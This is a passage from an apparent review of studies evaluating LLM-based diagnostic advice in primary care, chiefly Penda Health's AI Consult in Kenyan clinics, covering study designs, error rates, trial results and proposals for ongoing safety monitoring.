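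### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Everyone who rated a decision knew the patient's final diagnosis. Knowing this helps a rater notice a missed risk, but *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that reviewers who know the outcome overestimate how likely the correct diagnosis was at the time.

The effect can be large. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10. The case descriptions were identical except for the last sentence, which gave either a good or a bad outcome for the patient. The average score was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one.

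ClinTraj has rules against hindsight bias. The annotators saw only the evidence available at each checkpoint, and the judge is instructed not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supports it. These precautions are sensible, but knowing about a bias does not remove it, and the researchers did not measure how much remained. They could measure it by asking other clinicians to rate some of the same decisions without the final diagnosis. If hindsight did affect the ratings, the true rates of unsafe decisions are probably lower than those reported.

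The cases also limit how widely the results apply. Cardiology supplied 192 of the 300 cases, and about half of the patients in each hospital group had chronic coronary disease. The MIMIC-IV group excluded patients who died or needed intensive care, for whom a delayed decision could matter most. Other researchers can repeat the audit on ASCENT, which is public, but they would need the Chinese hospital's permission to check the records behind the 55.2% figure.

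## AI Consult in Kenya: diagnostic advice in working clinics

ClinTraj replayed old records, so its systems' advice could not affect patient care. Clinicians at Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, have used an LLM's advice with patients since February 2024. The tool, AI Consult, is built into the clinics' patient record system. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship.

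Before AI Consult, in 2019 and 2020, Penda built decision trees for some common conditions into its records. Along with other quality work, the trees raised adherence to national guidelines from about 40% to over 90% within a year. But these fixed rules covered only a few conditions, whereas an LLM can comment on any visit.

### How the tool works

The first version of AI Consult, described in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, ran only when a clinician pressed a button and chose one of four prompts. In January 2025, Penda replaced it with a version that runs automatically. This version checks the record whenever the clinician leaves one of five fields: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Penda had first tried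 running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives what the clinician has entered so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers. Its advice cannot take into account findings that nobody recorded, such as a rash. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, usually within three seconds.

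- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, and the clinician can choose whether to open the message.
- Red means a safety-critical problem, and the clinician has to read and acknowledge the message before going on.

The model's instructions contain a summary of the relevant local guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics, and examples of green, yellow and red answers. Penda adjusted the alerts mainly by changing these examples. For instance, Penda always required a red alert for missing vital signs, but relaxed the standard for the patient's history because early versions raised too many alerts about it. A fixed summary is simpler than retrieving guidelines for each case, but somebody has to rewrite it when a guideline changes.

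Suppose a mother brings in a two-year-old with a cough and a runny nose. The clinical officer types the history but forgets the temperature, and a red alert appears when she moves to the next field. She takes the temperature, which is normal, and a green tick replaces the alert. She then enters a diagnosis of viral infection and prescribes amoxicillin, an antibiotic. A second red alert appears, with a note that antibiotics do not work against viruses and a suggestion to remove the drug. She must acknowledge the alert but can keep the prescription, in which case Penda counts the visit as "left in red". If she deletes it, the tool checks again and will probably show green. Korom and colleagues show a real visit in which a clinician removed an unnecessary antibiotic after a red alert.

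### The 2025 quality-improvement study

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it logged its alerts without showing them ("shadow mode"). Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579 (20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without). The lower figure is probably right, because it matches the paper's count of included and excluded visits.

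Physicians looked for errors in a random sample of 5,666 visits, about one in seven. OpenAI selected the 108 physicians, 29 of whom were from Kenya. They read the notes without seeing the patients or knowing which group a visit belonged to. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, using worked examples as a guide. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

In the main period, from March 1, raters found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

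Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with a kappa of 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment. Random disagreement tends to make a real difference between groups look smaller, so it is unlikely to have produced the improvement. The raters' reliance on notes alone is a more serious problem, because the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. Errors in recording the history fell by 32%, twice as much as errors in diagnosis. Some of the apparent improvement in care may therefore reflect better documentation.

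The result also includes the effect of coaching. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance, and clinicians left red alerts unresolved almost as often as the shadow group. Penda then had respected colleagues at each clinic promote the tool, and showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts (the "left in red" rate) compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% of visits but stayed at about 40% in the shadow group. A clinic that installs the software without this coaching would probably see a smaller benefit.

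OpenAI funded the study, made the model and took part in the analysis. The raters did not know which group they were rating. This limits bias, but an independent test was still necessary.

This table gives the share of visits in which the study's raters found an error in a given part of the visit, by the tool's last colour for that part.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
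| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours follow the same order as the physicians' ratings for diagnosis and treatment, but carry no information for tests. A green tick is also weak reassurance, since the physicians found a diagnostic error in a fifth of the visits that ended in green and a treatment error in a third.

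### The safety study of the first version

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, retrospectively studied the version with the button. They analysed 1,469 visits from a random sample of those between July and September 2024 in which clinicians had asked for the tool's fullest review. That version's instructions did not include Kenyan guidelines.

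Licensed Kenyan doctors used written scoring criteria to compare the clinician's first notes, the LLM's advice and the final notes. Before scoring, they had a half-day workshop and a practice round on 30 records. The study had no comparison group without the tool.

The doctors judged that 115 of the 1,469 responses (7.8%) contained actively harmful advice, most often an unsuitable medicine. They rated the safety concern as major in 37 responses and minor in 78. The final notes reflected the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

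Safety concerns were far more common in the clinicians' own first notes, appearing in 547 records (37%). After the advice, the risk was fully gone in 67 of these and partly gone in 51. The paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated, but its results section gives 67. In 362 encounters, clinicians kept a risky plan even though the LLM had given helpful guidance.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%, or 118 of 547). The comparison is not as fair as it looks, because when the researchers re-examined the cases with major concerns, most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians "adopt" that kind of advice by leaving their plan unchanged, but they have to change it to adopt helpful advice. A clinician who ignored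 the tool completely could therefore produce much the same pattern. One evaluator also raised 10 of the 37 major concerns.

The same doctors rated 99% of the responses as fully or mostly in line with local guidelines. Only 14 responses were rated lower, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful ones were rated as aligned. A response can follow the guideline for the diagnosis in the notes and still be harmful because that diagnosis is wrong, or because one drug in a long answer is unsuitable. Harm therefore needs a separate rating, at least when guideline alignment is scored on a scale this coarse.

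Some of the mistakes involved local conditions and abbreviations. The model treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where readings are lower. It also expanded "FGC", a clinic abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

An earlier audit by Penda's quality team had found no harmful responses among the 99 it could score. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample that size would be less than one in a thousand. The two sets of reviewers most likely applied different standards.

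### The randomised trial

Neither study could show whether patients got better because of the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested this in all 16 clinics between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with the automatic version and 51 without it. Randomising clinicians made sense because a clinician who sees the advice for one patient may remember it for the next.

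The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then independently judged each reported event, without seeing the patient's group or the tool's output.

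Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it. If patients there did worse for other reasons, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was.

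There were 33 serious events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. The trial was too small to rule out rare harm.

The physicians' panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But checks on specific conditions showed no clear improvement. Among patients with a fever, 42% got correct treatment with the tool and 46% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Diagnosis of high blood pressure and of malnutrition in children did not clearly change either. Some of these checks covered few patients, but they come closer to measuring how well care followed guidelines than a general rating does.

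The panel rated the advice in 1,000 red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28%. Even if every decision to follow none of the advice was unjustified, at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed some of it, so partly following sound advice was apparently often not enough.

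### Why better-rated decisions can leave outcomes unchanged

Failures were rare, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. If the tool instead prevented 16% of failures, matching the reduction in diagnostic errors in the earlier study, there would be about three fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting that difference would take more than 80,000 patients, by a standard calculation using the trial's own assumptions. The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so an effect of that size remains possible.

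Even that assumes every failure results from an error the tool could prevent. Many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up on their own, as one of the researchers points out in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A child with a cold recovers with or without amoxicillin. Not prescribing it is still better care, because it saves money and slows antibiotic resistance, but those benefits would not be visible in a phone call two weeks later. Finding high blood pressure may prevent a stroke ten years later, but the trial could not detect that either.

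Earlier use of the tool may also have narrowed the difference between the trial's two groups. The quality-improvement study ended only four days before the trial began, and the trial assigned clinicians afresh, so some in the control group had probably just used the tool for 11 weeks. In the earlier study, the share of users' visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that users had learned to avoid common mistakes. The trial also added no incentives to use the advice, whereas Penda had coached clinicians heavily a month before.

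If any of these explanations is right, the tool may have improved care in ways the trial could not measure. But raters may instead reward notes for qualities that matter little to the patient. A study in Nigeria tested this second possibility directly.

### On-site physicians and laboratory tests in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano. Each worker interviewed a patient, drafted a care plan and revised it after receiving an LLM's comments. A physician then examined and treated the patient, and afterwards rated both plans without being told which was which. The study covered 660 visits, but the comparison of ratings uses only about 450 because a software fault showed the unassisted plan first in the early weeks.

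The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the LLM helped them give better care in 95% of visits. However, the physicians who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. Revision reduced the share of plans with a missing medicine by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, but it also added tests that the physicians considered useless.

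The results for laboratory tests were similar. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not their care plans included them. After the LLM's comments, workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. But they also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive. Among all the patients screened for anaemia, 11% had an abnormal result, so the added tests were positive less often than tests given to everyone with symptoms. Treatment for the three conditions did not improve.

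Academic physicians then reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients, and they saw a clear benefit.

| Who judged the plans for the same 59 patients | Error in the original plan | Change after the LLM's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the notes | 63% | 16 points lower |
| On-site physicians, who had examined the patient | 93% | 4 points lower, which could be chance |

The researchers picked these 59 because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large change after revision, so the percentages do not apply to patients in general. It is also unclear which group of physicians was right. Much of the disagreement concerned uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians, who had more training, may have judged its long-term risks more accurately, or the on-site physicians may have known that a patient would not take more pills.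 Whether the LLM appeared to help depended on which group judged it.

The workers did little to filter the advice. The LLM made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient, and 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. Among the suggestions workers followed, the share was 58%. Another LLM classified the suggestions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is small for a safeguard meant to keep good advice and reject bad.

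This makes the Kenyan ratings harder to interpret, because the raters in both the quality-improvement study and the trial also worked from notes. It does not prove that only the notes improved in Kenya. The Nigerian workers did not treat anyone in the study and got comments once, after finishing a plan, whereas Penda's tool can catch a missing temperature before the diagnosis.

### Written cases with Kenyan clinicians

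In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) found little sign that the models knew too little about Kenyan guidelines, which would have been a simple explanation for the modest results. They gave 507 short cases written by Kenyan nurses to five LLMs and to Kenyan doctors, most of whom had less than a year of experience. Six family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them. The doctors averaged 2.86 for agreement with guidelines, and the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72.

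The gap probably exaggerates the difference in knowledge. The doctors wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse who already knew the basics, and their typical answer was 100 words. The models' typical answers ran from 377 to 1,015 words, and their prompt told them to act as a professor of primary care and to use local guidelines. As in the Google study, length favours the models, and raters may also be able to tell from an answer's style whether a doctor or a model wrote it. Agreement between raters was low, with a kappa no higher than 0.55 on any measure and close to zero on some.

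LLMs tend to favour American guidance, but naming Kenya in the prompt seems to have kept the models' advice reasonably local. The weak points in the clinics are what the clinician records and which suggestions the clinician acts on, and tests on complete written cases don't measure either.

### What routine monitoring would need

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so monitoring it outside a trial is largely up to Penda. The three studies show what that monitoring would involve.

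Penda would have to log every response, along with the notes the model received and the versions of the model, the instructions and the guideline summary. Companies often update their models, which can change the advice even when nothing in the clinic has changed. Penda's system already records more than 8,000 model calls a day. Before switching to a new model, Penda could run it in shadow mode and compare its alerts with those of the current model.

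The log should show whether the clinician opened the message and what changed afterwards. The "left in red" rate was useful for this in 2025, when comparison with the shadow group showed that clinicians were mostly ignoring the alerts. But if the rate becomes a target, clinicians may learn to write whatever turns the alert green, and some red alerts are wrong. In the Lahore trial, AI-trained doctors did worse when the advice contained planted errors, which is a reason not to press staff to comply. A one-line reason for overriding a red alert would help reviewers distinguish good judgement from an unread message.

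Reviewers should read a random sample of responses that includes green and yellow ones as well as red, because an omission may raise no alert. Some reviewers should come from outside Penda, because the outside panel found much that Penda's own team had not. Given the Nigerian results, it would also be wise to have a physician re-examine a few patients on the same day, or to repeat a few laboratory tests, so that the review does not rest entirely on notes.

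During the trial, an independent safety board could recommend changing, suspending or stopping the tool, and researchers had to report serious events to it within 48 hours. Everyday use also needs a rule, agreed in advance, for when to suspend the tool. For example, reviewers might check 200 random responses a month and expect 4% of them, or eight, to be unsafe. If the tool were suspended whenever they found at least 16, chance alone would cause a suspension in fewer than one month in 100. But if the true rate doubled to 8%, reviewers would still have a nearly 50% chance of finding fewer than 16 in any single month. Checking more responses would reveal the increase sooner but take more of the reviewers' time.

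A monthly count is too slow for the worst cases, so any death or serious injury that the advice might have caused should trigger an immediate pause and review. Penda could keep the tool running in shadow mode during a suspension, so that reviewers could check whether a repair had worked on new patients' cases before clinicians saw the advice again.
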